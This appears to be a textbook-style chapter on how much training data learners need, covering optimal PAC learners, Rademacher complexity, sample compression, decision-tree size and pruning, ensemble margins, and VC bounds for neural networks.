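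These lower bounds prove that *some* source requires this much data, but other sources may require far less. Suppose a source draws inputs from two tight clusters that lie far apart, with the label yes in one and no in the other. A learner that places its boundary midway between the clusters needs one example from each. If the clusters are equally common, six draws include both with a probability of 97%. This is true for half-spaces over 10,000 input variables as well as for lines in the plane.

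The hard source also changes with ε. On the source for ε = 0.05 with 10,000 rare inputs, a learner that memorises the labels it has seen and guesses the rest reaches an expected error of 5% after about 34,700 examples and 0.5% after about 92,200. Reducing the error tenfold on this source therefore takes less than three times as much data, while the worst-case formula gives a tenfold increase. The formula grows faster because each smaller ε has a different hard source, with still rarer inputs.

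A large VC dimension therefore proves that any guarantee for the class requires a lot of data if it must hold for every possible data source. A learner may still need less data on a particular source, such as photographs or English sentences.

### Learners that reach the optimal rate

In the realisable setting, the upper bound has a factor ln(1/ε) that the lower bound lacks, and some learners do need that extra data. For example, with 80 equally likely inputs, the class of rules that answer yes on at most four of them has VC dimension 4. If the truth is "no" everywhere, a learner that answers yes on as many unseen inputs as it can has an error of 5% until fewer than four inputs remain unseen, which takes about 240 draws. A learner that answers yes on as few inputs as possible makes no errors from the start. Both learners choose from the same class and fit the data perfectly, so the difference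 comes entirely from the training procedure.

Ehrenfeucht and colleagues asked whether every class has a learner that doesn't need the extra factor. The question stayed open for about a quarter of a century. In 2015, Simon nearly removed the factor with a learner that trains several classifiers on separate data sets and takes a majority vote. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed it completely by letting the classifiers' training sets overlap. This learner needs a number of examples of order (*d* + ln(1/δ))/ε, which matches the lower bound.

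*Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) describes how Hanneke's method divides the data into four parts, keeps one for further division, and makes three recursive calls, each leaving out a different one of the other three. With 4,096 examples, this produces 729 overlapping training sets. Larsen (2022) proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that bagging, a much older and simpler method that Breiman introduced in 1996, does just as well. Bagging trains each voter on a random resample of the data, and it is enough for the number of voters to grow with the logarithm of the sample size.

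Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) reduced the method to three voters in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*. Their version splits the data into three equal blocks, trains any consistent classifier on each, and takes the majority vote. The vote is wrong only on inputs where at least two classifiers err. Each classifier's mistakes lie in a region that its block happened to miss, and these regions overlap little because the blocks are independent.

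These results concern how fast the required amount of data grows. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's bound has a constant of 10 million, so for rectangles with ε = δ = 0.05 it gives about 1.4 billion examples, while the older argument gives 1,937. The factor that the new learners remove, ln(1/ε), is only about 3 at this ε. The results matter more for the question of where complexity lies, because the proof of optimality holds for a learner that can return a rule from outside the class. For example, the majority vote of three rectangles is usually not a rectangle.

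When the best hypothesis has a sizeable error, this refinement is unnecessary: *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) notes that minimising the training error is already optimal in the agnostic setting. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settled the cases in between. If the best hypothesis in the class has true error *L*, their learner's error exceeds *L* by an amount of order

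√(*L*(*d* + ln(1/δ))/*m*) + (*d* + ln(1/δ))/*m*,

and no learner can do better in the worst case. With *L* = 0 only the second term remains, and the number of examples grows like *d*/ε. With *L* well above zero the square root dominates, and the number grows like *d*/ε². The constant in this bound is 700 million.

### Rademacher complexity

*Rademacher complexity* depends on the inputs that are actually in the training set, whereas the VC dimension depends on the worst inputs that a source could produce. Each input is labelled +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss. A hypothesis's score is the average, over the inputs, of its predictions, also +1 or −1, multiplied by these random labels. The Rademacher complexity is the highest score in the class, averaged over all possible coin tosses. It is 0 for a single hypothesis and 1 for a class that shatters the inputs. It equals one minus twice the average,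 over random labels, of the lowest training error that the class can achieve.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class has a true error of at most its training error, plus the Rademacher complexity, plus 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2*m*)). With *m* = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.04.

Take half-spaces over 10,000 inputs again, with 10,000 examples. If the examples are all different and in general position, half-spaces shatter them, the Rademacher complexity is 1, and the bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it guarantees nothing better than guessing. Now suppose the source produces only five different examples, 2,000 times each. A hypothesis must give identical examples the same label, so at best it matches the majority of the random labels in each group. The Rademacher complexity is then at most 0.018, and the generalisation gap is at most about 6 percentage points.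 The class and its VC dimension are the same in both cases.

A finite VC dimension *d* limits the Rademacher complexity on any *m* training inputs, and Mathiasen and colleagues use the bound 60√(*d*/*m*). Because Rademacher complexity is defined using only the training inputs, one can also estimate it by labelling those inputs at random and measuring how well the class can fit the labels. It is still a property of the class, so it does not depend on which hypothesis the learner returns.

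### Rules that a few examples determine

The smallest rectangle around all the tasty papayas depends on at most four of them: the leftmost, the rightmost, the highest and the lowest. Floyd and Warmuth (1995) use this example to explain *sample compression*. In a compression scheme, a compressor selects a few labelled examples from the training set, perhaps with a short string of extra bits, and a reconstructor turns them into a hypothesis. The hypothesis must correctly label every example in the training set, including those the compressor discarded.

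In *Relating Data Compression and Learnability* (1986), Littlestone and Warmuth proved that such a scheme guarantees generalisation, using another union bound, this time over subsets of the data. Any four fixed positions in the training set, say the 3rd, 10th, 57th and 90th, determine a rectangle that does not depend on the remaining *m* − 4 examples, so those examples are a fair test of it. If the rectangle's true error is above ε, it passes the test with probability at most (1 − ε)^(*m* − 4). The number of ways to choose at most four positions grows like *m*^4/24, far more slowly than this probability shrinks. For ε = δ = 0.05, 483 examples are enough, which is a quarter of what the growth function gives and not far above the 351 from the argument about border strips.

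The description-length guarantee is the special case in which the compressor keeps no examples and sends only bits. Keeping examples extends the idea to infinite classes, because four papayas can pick out one of infinitely many rectangles. It can even work when the VC dimension is infinite. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of learners that separate two groups of points, scaled to length 1, with a gap of width γ between each group and the boundary. The rules these learners produce depend on the order of 1/γ² examples, even when each input consists of infinitely many numbers.

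Littlestone and Warmuth also asked whether, conversely, every class of finite VC dimension *d* has a compression scheme whose size does not grow with the training set. Floyd and Warmuth later conjectured that O(*d*) examples, meaning at most a constant times *d*, are enough. Researchers found schemes of this size for many particular classes, but the early schemes for classes in general kept a number of examples that grew with the logarithm of the training set's size.

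Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Proper PAC learning is compressing*, answered the question with a scheme of size 2^O(*d*). For any weighting of the training examples, some hypothesis learned from a small subset of them is right on at least two thirds of the weight. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a result from game theory, some mixture of these hypotheses is therefore right with probability at least two thirds on every example. A majority vote of 2^O(*d*) hypotheses drawn from the mixture then gets every example right, and the compressor keeps the small subsets that produced those hypotheses. The number of hypotheses is exponential in *d* because it depends on the VC dimension of the *dual* class, in which inputs and hypotheses swap roles, and that can be as large as about 2^(*d* + 1).

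In November 2026, Cai and colleagues reduced the size to O(*d*² log² *d*) examples and O(*d* log² *d*) extra bits. Their compressor keeps a set of examples, whose labels it can ignore, instead of recording the voters one at a time. These examples divide the class into groups of hypotheses that agree on all of them, and the first hypothesis in each group, in an order fixed beforehand, becomes a voter. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, *k* examples create at most (*k* + 1)^*d* groups. Another O(*d* log *d*) labelled examples determine the voters' weights. The compressor adds examples in rounds until the voters are good enough. Each unsuccessful round spreads the mixture more evenly over the groups by at least a fixed amount, and the number of groups limits how far it can spread, so O(*d* log *d*) rounds are enough.

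Cogentic, an AI system in which several agents work together, found this proof. It ran on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model and was instructed to resolve the conjecture, with no hints about how. It first produced a scheme of size about *d*^16, then improved it to about *d*^6, *d*^3 and finally *d*², for about $344 in total. The human authors then simplified the proof and connected it to earlier work.

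The result doesn't reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Through the compression argument, a scheme of this size gives a bound that grows roughly like *d*²/ε, while Hanneke's learner already achieves *d*/ε. The result also limits only the size of the compressed data, not the computing time. It matters because it connects two kinds of complexity much more tightly than before. If the VC dimension of a class is small, then any training set that the class can fit has a fairly small core from which a fixed procedure can recover all the labels. This fails when there are infinitely many possible labels, because some learnable classes then have no scheme of bounded size.

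The linear conjecture is still open. Some classes require at least *d* examples, and nobody has found a class with yes/no labels that requires more. Cai and colleagues' scheme reconstructs a weighted vote, which may lie outside the class. Later in November, Chernikov (2026) showed in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* that one can always reconstruct a member of the class, but the scheme in that paper has size 2^O(*d*).

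## The size of a decision tree and the data it needs

Decision trees suit the counting argument well. A tree consists of separate tests that a learner can add or remove one at a time, so the sizes of two trees are easy to compare. For very small problems, researchers have built every tree that fits a training set and checked whether the smaller ones predict better.

### How a tree classifies and how it grows

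A decision tree classifies a papaya through a series of tests. It might first test whether the fruit is yellow, then test yellow fruit for softness and other fruit for bruises. Each test is an *internal node*. Each path ends at a *leaf*, which holds the label for every papaya that reaches it. If every test has two outcomes, a tree with *N* leaves has *N* − 1 internal nodes. When the inputs are measurements, a test usually compares one of them with a threshold, as in "softness at most 4".

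Finding the best tree of a given size is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every problem. Most learners therefore grow trees greedily. They start with all the examples in one leaf, try every possible test, keep the one that makes the two resulting groups most uniform, and repeat this on each group. CART, a standard learner from 1984, measures uniformity by the *Gini index*, the chance that two random draws from a group, with replacement, have different labels. For five tasty and five bad papayas the index is 0.5. A test that sends four tasty papayas and one bad one to one side lowers it to 0.32 on both sides. A greedy learner never revises an earlier test, so it can miss tests that only help together. If papayas are tasty when they are yellow or soft but not both, and all four combinations are equally common, neither test alone changes the index.

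The simplest measures of a tree's size are the number of leaves and the number of internal nodes. Depth is the number of tests on the longest path, and a tree with 64 leaves can have any depth from 6 to 63. Average path length is the average number of tests an example goes through. Total description length also counts the bits needed to specify each test, so it depends on how many features the learner could have tested.

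### Counting trees

Suppose there are *p* yes/no features. There is one shape of tree with two leaves, two with three leaves, five with four, and 429 with eight. These are the *Catalan numbers*, and a tree with *N* leaves has Catalan(*N* − 1) possible shapes. Each of its *N* − 1 tests can use any of the *p* features, and each leaf can have either label, so the number of trees is at most

Catalan(*N* − 1) · *p*^(*N* − 1) · 2^*N*.

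With 20 features and 8 leaves, the formula gives about 141 trillion trees, though the number of different hypotheses is smaller because many trees make the same predictions. If one of these trees makes no errors, the counting bound gives a sample size of 712 at ε = δ = 0.05. For 64 leaves it gives about 6,330. Each extra leaf multiplies the number of trees by roughly 8*p*, or 160 here, and so adds about 100 examples. Adding a feature has much less effect. Doubling the number of features to 40 adds only 97 examples for the 8-leaf tree.

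These figures assume that the designer fixed the number of leaves in advance. A code that covers trees of every size removes that assumption. It can use one bit at each node to mark it as a test or a leaf, five bits to name the feature in each test, and one bit for each leaf's label, so a tree with *N* leaves takes 8*N* − 6 bits. The description-length bound then gives 864 examples for 8 leaves and 7,075 for 64, so choosing the size after seeing the data requires 12 to 21% more examples than fixing it in advance.

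Limiting depth gives a different class of trees. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, cite a figure of about 8.4 × 10^18 trees of depth 4 over 20 features, counting only the tests. The learner also uses the data to choose the leaf labels, so the bound must count those too. This gives about 4.4 × 10^23 trees and 1,149 examples.

### Trees that test measurements

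Thresholds can be any real number, so there are infinitely many possible trees, and complexity is measured by the VC dimension instead of the number of trees. In *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features*, Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2022) derived the exact VC dimension of a *stump*, a tree with a single test. For ℓ real-valued features, it is the largest *d* for which the number of ways to choose half of *d* points (rounding down) is at most 2ℓ.

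With 20 features, this gives a VC dimension of 7. Each feature puts the seven points in order, and a threshold can cut off the first three or the last three, so one feature can separate at most two groups of three. Seven points contain 35 such groups, so at least 18 features are needed. The proof that 18 are enough pairs groups that share no points and puts each pair at opposite ends of one ordering. Eight points would need 35 features. The dimension grows very slowly with the number of features, and is only 16 with 10,000.

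For a tree of fixed shape with *L* leaves and ℓ features, Leboeuf and colleagues proved that the VC dimension is at most of order *L* log(*L*ℓ). Each test can divide *m* points in at most about ℓ*m* ways, so the whole tree can divide them in at most (14*m*ℓ)^(*L* − 1) ways. To shatter the points, it must be able to divide them in about 2^(*m* − 1) ways. With 8 leaves and 20 features, the upper bound is too small for this when there are more than 104 points. The VC dimension is also at least *L*, because *L* − 1 thresholds on one feature can put *L* points into separate leaves. In the worst case, then, the data a tree class needs grows in proportion to the number of leaves, up to a logarithmic factor.

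*Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) uses a VC dimension of 2^*d* · (*d* + ln *p*) for trees of depth *d* over *p* features. This matches the other formula, since a tree of depth *d* has up to 2^*d* leaves.

With the bound on divisions, the ghost-sample argument gives a requirement of about 6,350 examples for an 8-leaf tree of fixed shape on 20 measurements, compared with 712 for yes/no features. As with the rectangles, much of that difference arises because the argument is loose.

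### Pruning as a charge for size

A tree grown until it fits every example is usually too large, so most learning algorithms then prune it. *Subtree replacement* turns an internal node and everything below it into a single leaf. *Subtree raising* removes a node together with one of its branches and moves the other branch up. Harviainen, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Decision Tree Pruning Revisited*, showed that finding the best replacements takes polynomial time, while finding the best way to raise subtrees is NP-complete. On benchmark data, the usual heuristics came close to the best possible trade-off between size and training errors. Deciding how heavily to penalise each leaf is harder.

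*Cost-complexity pruning* adds a penalty of α training errors for each leaf. Suppose a branch with five leaves makes 2 errors on the training set, and a single leaf in its place would make 10. The branch avoids 8 errors by using 4 extra leaves, so the learner removes it if α is 2 or more. The learner chooses α by cross-validation. It repeatedly sets aside part of the training data, prunes a tree grown on the rest, and keeps the value of α that works best on the data set aside.

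Under *minimum description length*, the learner looks for the tree that minimises its own length in bits plus the length of a list of the training examples it gets wrong. If a tree makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 examples, correcting one of them shortens the list by about 3.2 bits, because there are fewer ways to place the remaining 99. A leaf adds 8 bits in the code above, so it has to correct at least three mistakes to be worth adding.

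A third approach uses a generalisation bound to set the penalty for tree size. Leboeuf and colleagues compared two such methods, their own and one that Kearns and Mansour proposed in 1998, with cost-complexity pruning and *reduced-error pruning*, which removes branches that do not reduce error on held-out examples. They used 25 data sets, randomly split each one 25 times into 85% training and 15% test data, and grew trees of up to 75 leaves.

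| Method | Mean test accuracy | Mean number of leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 78.5% | 37.0 |
| Cost-complexity | 77.8% | 6.2 |
| Reduced-error | 79.2% | 7.3 |
| Kearns and Mansour's bound | 80.2% | 15.6 |
| Leboeuf and colleagues' bound | 80.0% | 12.0 |

Leboeuf and colleagues take this as a sign that the VC dimension is a suitable measure of a tree's capacity to generalise, but both bounds needed tuning before they worked. Kearns and Mansour's formula overestimated the true error so badly that Leboeuf and colleagues multiplied its penalty by a constant, which they chose by cross-validation from values between 10^−20 and 1. In their own bound, they weighted each training error at about 31 units instead of 2, using one of the 25 data sets to set the weight. The experiment therefore supports a penalty that depends on the leaves and features in the way the theory describes, but not the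 size of penalty that the theory gives. There was also little to gain from better pruning on these data, where trees with 37 leaves were less than two percentage points worse than the best pruned ones.

### Leaves that few examples reach

Counting leaves treats them all alike, even if most of them classify few examples. *Generalization in decision trees and DNF* (Golea, Bartlett and colleagues, 1997) compares a larger tree that classifies most examples in very few of its leaves with a smaller tree that spreads them evenly across its leaves. The larger tree may be simpler, since a small tree could approximate it well.

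Their measure is the *effective number of leaves*. If *P_i* is the share of training examples that reach leaf *i*, then

*N*_eff = *N* · (1 − Σ(*P_i* − 1/*N*)²).

They proved that a tree of depth *d* that fits all *m* examples has a true error of at most a constant times √(*N*_eff · *V* · log² *m* · log *d* / *m*), where *V* is the VC dimension of the individual tests. Their proof treats the tree as a weighted vote of its leaves, with each leaf weighted by its share of the examples.

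Multiplying out the formula gives *N*_eff = *N* + 1 − *N* Σ*P_i*². For a tree with 64 leaves, the effective number is 64 if the examples are spread evenly over all the leaves and 1 if they all fall in one leaf. If they are spread evenly over four leaves, Σ*P_i*² is ¼ and the effective number is 49, even though the other 60 leaves are empty. The effective number is small only when one leaf holds a large majority of the examples. With 90% of them in one leaf and the rest spread thinly over the others, it is about 13.

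An intermediate step in the proof gives a better bound for the four-leaf case. It bounds the error by twice the share of examples outside the busiest leaves, plus a term that depends on the share in the least busy leaf of that group. When the examples are split equally among four leaves, the first part is zero and the second is proportional to 4² = 16, so the 60 empty leaves do not affect the bound. Golea and colleagues acknowledge that a single number is unlikely to give the best bound for every distribution of examples, and suggest optimising the intermediate bound numerically.

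The square root also makes the result less useful. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if the ordinary VC bound limits the error to *E*, the new bound limits it to √(*E* · *N*_eff/*N*), which is an improvement only if *N*_eff/*N* is smaller than *E*. For the tree with 90% of its examples in one leaf, an ordinary limit of 10% would rise to 14%, and one of 50% would fall to 32%. So the effective number of leaves helps mainly with trees that are too large for the ordinary bound to be informative. It also depends on both the tree and the data, so the same tree can be simple for one source of papayas and complex for another.

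### Do smaller trees predict better?

Murphy and Pazzani (1994) ran the most direct test, in *Exploring the Decision Forest*. They used five yes/no features, A, B, X, Y and Z, and the rule "(X and Y and Z) or (A and B)", which takes a tree with at least 8 internal nodes. In each of 100 trials, they picked 20 of the 32 possible inputs at random for training, used a massively parallel computer to build every tree that fitted all 20, and measured each tree's error on the other 12.

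On average, there were 377 such trees with 8 nodes and more than 5,000 with 13. From 7 nodes up to 16, average error rose with size, as expected if smaller trees generalise better. But trees with 5 nodes had lower average error than trees with 4, and trees with 7 had lower average error than trees with 6. When the smallest tree that fitted had 6 nodes, a random 8-node tree was more accurate than the smallest one 56% of the time and equally accurate 21% of the time.

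In 1,000 further trials, though, the smaller of two randomly chosen trees was more likely to be the more accurate one, and its advantage usually grew with the difference in size. When the true rule was just "A" or "A and B", the smallest trees were the best. Webb's *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (1996) reports that a follow-up by Murphy found the same dependence on the true rule, with a bias towards simple trees working for simple rules and a bias towards complex trees working for complex ones.

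This is consistent with the counting bound, which requires 588 examples for trees with 8 internal nodes over five features. The experiment used 20, too few for the bound to guarantee anything about trees of that size.

Webb challenged the preference for small trees in another way, by making trees larger without changing their predictions on the training set. Suppose a leaf covers papayas with colour of at most 5, and its three training examples are all tasty and have a softness of at most 5. The training set also has five papayas with a softness above 5, all of them bad and outside this leaf. An ordinary learner labels the part of the leaf with softness above 5 "tasty", even though it contains no training examples. Webb's program compares the evidence for each label using (*P* + 1)/(*T* + 2), where *P* of *T* examples have that label. This gives 4/5 for "tasty" and 6/7 for "bad", so the program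 adds a branch that labels this region "bad".

Webb applied this to trees from C4.5, another standard learner, on 13 data sets with 100 random splits each. The number of nodes typically rose by about 50%. Accuracy rose significantly in 15 of 26 comparisons, which covered trees with and without pruning, and fell significantly in two. The gains were small, at most 1.6 percentage points, but they went against the idea that the smaller of two trees that agree on the training set should usually predict better.

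The number of nodes is a poor measure of complexity here because the learner added the extra nodes by a fixed procedure that can't change the training error, and did not use them to fit any labels. As Webb notes, size also depends on how a rule is written, since "age from 20 to 40" is the same rule as "age from 20 to 30, or from 30 to 40".

### Trees that keep growing

A different problem appears when there is plenty of data. Oates and Jensen (1997), in *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity*, trained C4.5 on 19 data sets with five pruning methods. For each data set they increased the training set in steps of 5% and found the point at which accuracy came within one percentage point of its final value. They then measured how tree size changed as they added data beyond that point.

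With C4.5's default pruning, accuracy levelled off before all the training data had been used on 16 of the 19 data sets, but the trees kept growing roughly linearly with the number of examples. Randomly discarding the surplus examples made trees 38% smaller on average and reduced accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy rose on eight of the 16 data sets and fell on the other eight.

Noise in the labels is one likely reason that trees grow with the data. If one papaya in ten has the wrong label, a tree that fits every example needs extra leaves for the mislabelled ones, and more data means more of these leaves. Pruning should remove them, but with three of the five methods the trees still grew with the data. Elomaa and Kääriäinen (2001) call this linear growth a well-known problem with growing trees and then pruning them.

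A guaranteed error of 5% requires about 100 examples per leaf, so a tree that fits 5,000 examples can have around 50 leaves. If the number of leaves grows in proportion to the data, the guarantee never improves, although the tree's actual accuracy may be steady.

One can estimate how much data a tree will need in practice by extrapolating from its error on smaller training sets. Frey and Fisher (1999), in *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, fitted power laws to the error of C4.5 trees at different training set sizes and used them to project the error at larger sizes. If error falls as 1/√*m*, for example, halving it takes four times as many examples. Such a projection applies only to the data set it came from, but it avoids the worst-case assumptions of the bounds.

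### Searching for the best small tree

The bounds hold for whichever tree the learner returns, so a better search can lower the training error without weakening the guarantee. Much recent work therefore replaces greedy growth with an exact or nearly exact search. Heile and colleagues search for all the trees that score close to the best, where the score is the number of training errors plus a fixed penalty per leaf. Their program, PRAXIS, needs only polynomial time per tree, whereas earlier exact methods could take exponential time, and it recovers almost all of these trees in their tests.

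Someone can then pick a tree from this set that is fairer or makes more medical sense. The uniform convergence guarantee holds for whichever tree they pick, whatever their reason, as long as the designer fixed the features and the depth limit beforehand. For trees of depth at most 4 built on 20 yes/no features, 11,625 examples are enough for every tree's training error to be within 0.05 of its true error, with 95% confidence.

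Allowing richer tests can also make trees smaller. *Optimal Hypersurface Decision Trees* (He, 2025) gives an exact method for trees whose tests are curved boundaries instead of thresholds on one feature. On one synthetic data set with curved classes, ordinary trees needed 45 to 48 tests for a plausible fit. Trees with curved tests often did better at much smaller sizes, and the largest gain in test accuracy over the best ordinary tree was nearly 30 percentage points.

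But a curved test adds more to a tree's complexity than a threshold does. With 1,000 points and two measurements, there are about 2,000 ways to place a threshold and about 8 trillion ways to place a quadratic curve through five of the points. The bounds use the logarithms of these counts, so one curve adds about as much to them as four thresholds. A tree with curved tests therefore needs less data only if each curve replaces more than four ordinary tests, which may well happen when the true boundary is curved.

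A learner can also use fewer labels by choosing which examples to have labelled. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues proved that the number of labels needed then grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of unlabelled examples *n*. Their proof requires that no path tests the same feature twice and that the inputs lie on a regular grid, and they show that the saving can disappear without these conditions. The bound is far too large to be useful for trees and datasets of ordinary size, because it contains the factor (ln *n*)^(2*d* + 2), which is about 250 billion for depth *d* = 4 and a million examples.

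### Why adding trees need not cause overfitting

Many of the best tree-based methods combine hundreds of trees. A *random forest* is bagging applied to trees, with each test limited to a random subset of the features. *Boosting* builds trees one after another, each concentrating on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong, and combines them by weighted vote. If a learner could freely choose 500 trees of 64 leaves each, the counting bound would require about 3.1 million examples. Elder Research's *The Generalization Paradox of Ensembles* (2020) argues that such complexity does not lead to overfitting in practice.

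For forests, the explanation is averaging. A single large tree changes a lot if a few training examples change. Suppose the predictions of individual trees vary from sample to sample with variance σ², and the correlation between any two trees is ρ. The average of *B* trees then has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*B*.

With ρ = 0.3, ten trees reduce the variance to 0.37σ² and a hundred to about 0.31σ², and more trees bring it closer to 0.3σ². Each tree is another random draw from the same procedure, not chosen to correct the errors of the others, so the forest's prediction stabilises as trees are added. The relevant complexity is therefore that of the procedure, which does not grow with the number of trees. The forest can still overfit if the procedure does, since averaging removes only the part of the error that differs from tree to tree.

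Elder Research also describes *bumping*, which likewise trains trees on resamples but keeps only the one with the lowest error on the original data. That tree usually beats one trained in the ordinary way, but by less than an ensemble does, so some of the ensemble's benefit must come from averaging and not from finding one better tree.

Averaging does not explain boosting in the same way, because each boosted tree does depend on the earlier ones. Schapire, Freund and colleagues offered a different account, based on *margins*. The margin of an example is the share of the weighted vote for its correct label minus the share for the wrong one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Their theorem, as Golea and colleagues restate it, covers every weighted vote over a class with VC dimension *d*. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true error is at most the share of training examples with a margin of θ or less,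 plus a term of order

√((*d* log²(*m*/*d*)/θ² + log(1/δ))/*m*).

The bound does not depend on the number of trees, because a small random committee can stand in for a vote with wide margins. If *k* trees are drawn at random in proportion to their voting weights, the chance that this committee overstates an example's margin by θ/2 or more is at most e^(−*k*θ²/8). For θ = 0.5, a committee of 148 brings this chance below 1%, whether the full vote has a thousand trees or a million. A boosted ensemble can therefore keep adding trees after it has fitted every example, and the bound improves if this widens the margins.

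The theorem explains why there is no penalty on the number of trees, but it can't be used to work out how many examples are needed. Suppose each tree has a VC dimension *d* of 100 and every training example has a margin above 0.5. Even if the unstated constant in the bound were 1, the added term would be about 0.92 with 10,000 examples and 0.18 with a million. Larger trees may widen the margins, but they also raise *d*, so the size of each tree still matters.

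## How the size of a neural network is measured

The weights of a neural network are as easy to count as the tests in a decision tree, but their number is a much poorer guide to how much data the learner needs. Researchers have been proposing measures to replace it for about thirty years.

### Units, weights and layers

A neural network consists of *units*. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the *bias*, and applies a fixed function, the *activation*, to the total. The most common activation in practice is the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Older theory often used a *threshold*, which outputs one of two values, or a *sigmoid*, a smooth version of the threshold.

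The units form *layers*, and each layer usually takes the outputs of the one before as its inputs. The *width* of a layer is its number of units, the *depth* of the network is its number of layers, and the layers before the last are *hidden*. A papaya network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output unit has three weights for each hidden unit and four for the output unit, or 13 in total, counting biases as weights. The designer chooses how the units are arranged, and training sets the weights.

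### Counting the weights

*What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1989) extended the counting of labellings from single half-spaces to networks of threshold units. A threshold unit with *k* weights is a half-space rule over its own inputs, so it can label *m* points in at most about (e*m*/*k*)^*k* ways. Fixing the first unit's outputs on these points also fixes the second unit's inputs, so the same limit applies to the second unit, and so on through the network. Multiplying the limits for all *N* units gives at most (e*Nm*/*W*)^*W* labellings for a network with *W* weights. The VC dimension is therefore at most 2*W* log₂(e*N*).

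Baum and Haussler derived a sample size from this. If *m* is at least (32*W*/ε) ln(32*N*/ε) and the network misclassifies at most a fraction ε/2 of the training examples, its true error is almost certainly at most ε. They called the constant 32 an overestimate and suggested ignoring it and the logarithm in practice. That leaves about *W*/ε examples, or ten per weight for an error of 10%. Widrow had already suggested the same rule of thumb from experience.

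For a network with 1.65 million weights and a target error of 10%, the rule gives 16.5 million training examples. The full formula gives 7.9 billion if the network has 10,000 units. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, or one for every 33 weights, yet networks of this size learn it well. Li and Xu (2026) trained one with 1.72 million weights for *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*. It fitted nearly every training image and misclassified only 5.8% of the test images. For that error, the rule gives 30 million examples.

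Baum and Haussler also showed that a threshold network with one hidden layer can shatter about as many points as it has weights, so the rule is not just a product of loose proofs. With two inputs, one can draw a line through any two points and place the boundaries of two hidden units just on either side of it, so that the narrow strip between them contains only those two points. With 1,000 inputs, a strip can pick out 1,000 chosen points in the same way. A hundred hidden units make 50 strips, which can pick out 50,000 points. In any labelling of 100,000 points, one of the two labels occurs at most 50,000 times, so the strips can cover the points with that label and the output unit can give the other label everywhere else. The network has 100,201 weights and a VC dimension of at least 100,000. By the lower bound of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, some source then requires about 31,000 examples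 to reach an error of 10%.

Unused weights add much less to the number of examples needed than weights in use. If training sets all but *W* of the weights to zero, the total number of connections enters Baum and Haussler's formula only through its logarithm. For a network with 1.65 million connections that ends up with 1,000 active units, the formula gives about twice as many examples at 10% error as it would if the designer had known in advance which connections to keep.

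### Depth and the digits of a weight

The VC dimension of a threshold network with *W* weights grows like *W* log *W* at any depth. For ReLU networks, it also depends on the number of layers, *L*. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that it is at most of order *WL* log *W*, and that some networks reach the order of *WL* log(*W*/*L*).

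Their proof of the lower bound stores labels in the digits of the weights, much as the one-parameter sine rule does. Suppose the first layer contains 10,000 weights, each a number with 20 binary digits. Each input specifies one digit, such as digit 7 of number 4,312. The first layer selects the number, each later group of five layers strips off one digit, and the network outputs the specified digit. Since the digits can be anything, the network can label all 200,000 inputs in every possible way with 103 layers and only 10,642 weights. ReLU units can do this because they can pass a number on intact for later layers to read, whereas a threshold unit passes on only one bit.

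The upper bound also counts weights near the input more heavily. In a network with 20 layers, a weight in the first layer counts 20 times and a weight in the last layer counts once.

For a network with 1.65 million weights in 20 layers, *WL* log *W* is about 470 million. As with the sine rule, finite precision limits the true VC dimension, which cannot exceed 52.8 million with 32-bit weights. This limit is still about a thousand times the number of CIFAR-10 training images.

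### The size of the weights

Bartlett's earlier paper, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, argues for a measure that ignores the number of weights. A network's output is a number, and only its sign decides the prediction. Training pushes the output towards +1 or −1, so most training examples end up with a wide *margin*, here the output multiplied by the correct label. If the average squared error is 0.01, for example, at most 4% of the examples can be wrong or have a margin below 0.5, because each of these adds at least 0.25 to the total squared error.

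When margins are wide, small changes in the output don't change any predictions, so nearly identical functions can be counted as one. The fat-shattering dimension then replaces the VC dimension. Bartlett proved that the true error is at most the share of training examples with a margin below γ, plus a term of order √(*d*/*m*), ignoring logarithms, where *d* is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ/16 and *m* is the number of training examples.

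For sigmoid networks of depth *L*, *d* is at most of order

*B*² (*cA*)^(*L*(*L* + 1)) log *n* / γ^(2*L*),

where *n* is the number of inputs, *B* limits the size of each input, *c* is a constant, and *A* limits the sum of the magnitudes of the weights going into any unit. The number of units does not appear, for much the same reason that the margin bound for boosting does not depend on the number of trees. If a unit's weights sum to at most *A*, a random sample of its inputs, of order *A*²/γ² of them, approximates its total to within about γ, however many inputs it has.

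Bartlett offered this as a plausible explanation of why networks often succeed with fewer examples than weights. It also supports two common practices that keep weights small, weight decay and stopping training early. The result is weaker for deeper networks, because doubling *A* multiplies the limit on *d* by 64 for a network with two layers and by about a billion for one with five.

### Products over the layers

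Later bounds reduced the cost of depth. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2018), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, proved that the Rademacher complexity of a class of ReLU networks is at most

*B* · *F*₁ · *F*₂ ⋯ *F*_L · (√(2*L* ln 2) + 1) / √*m*.

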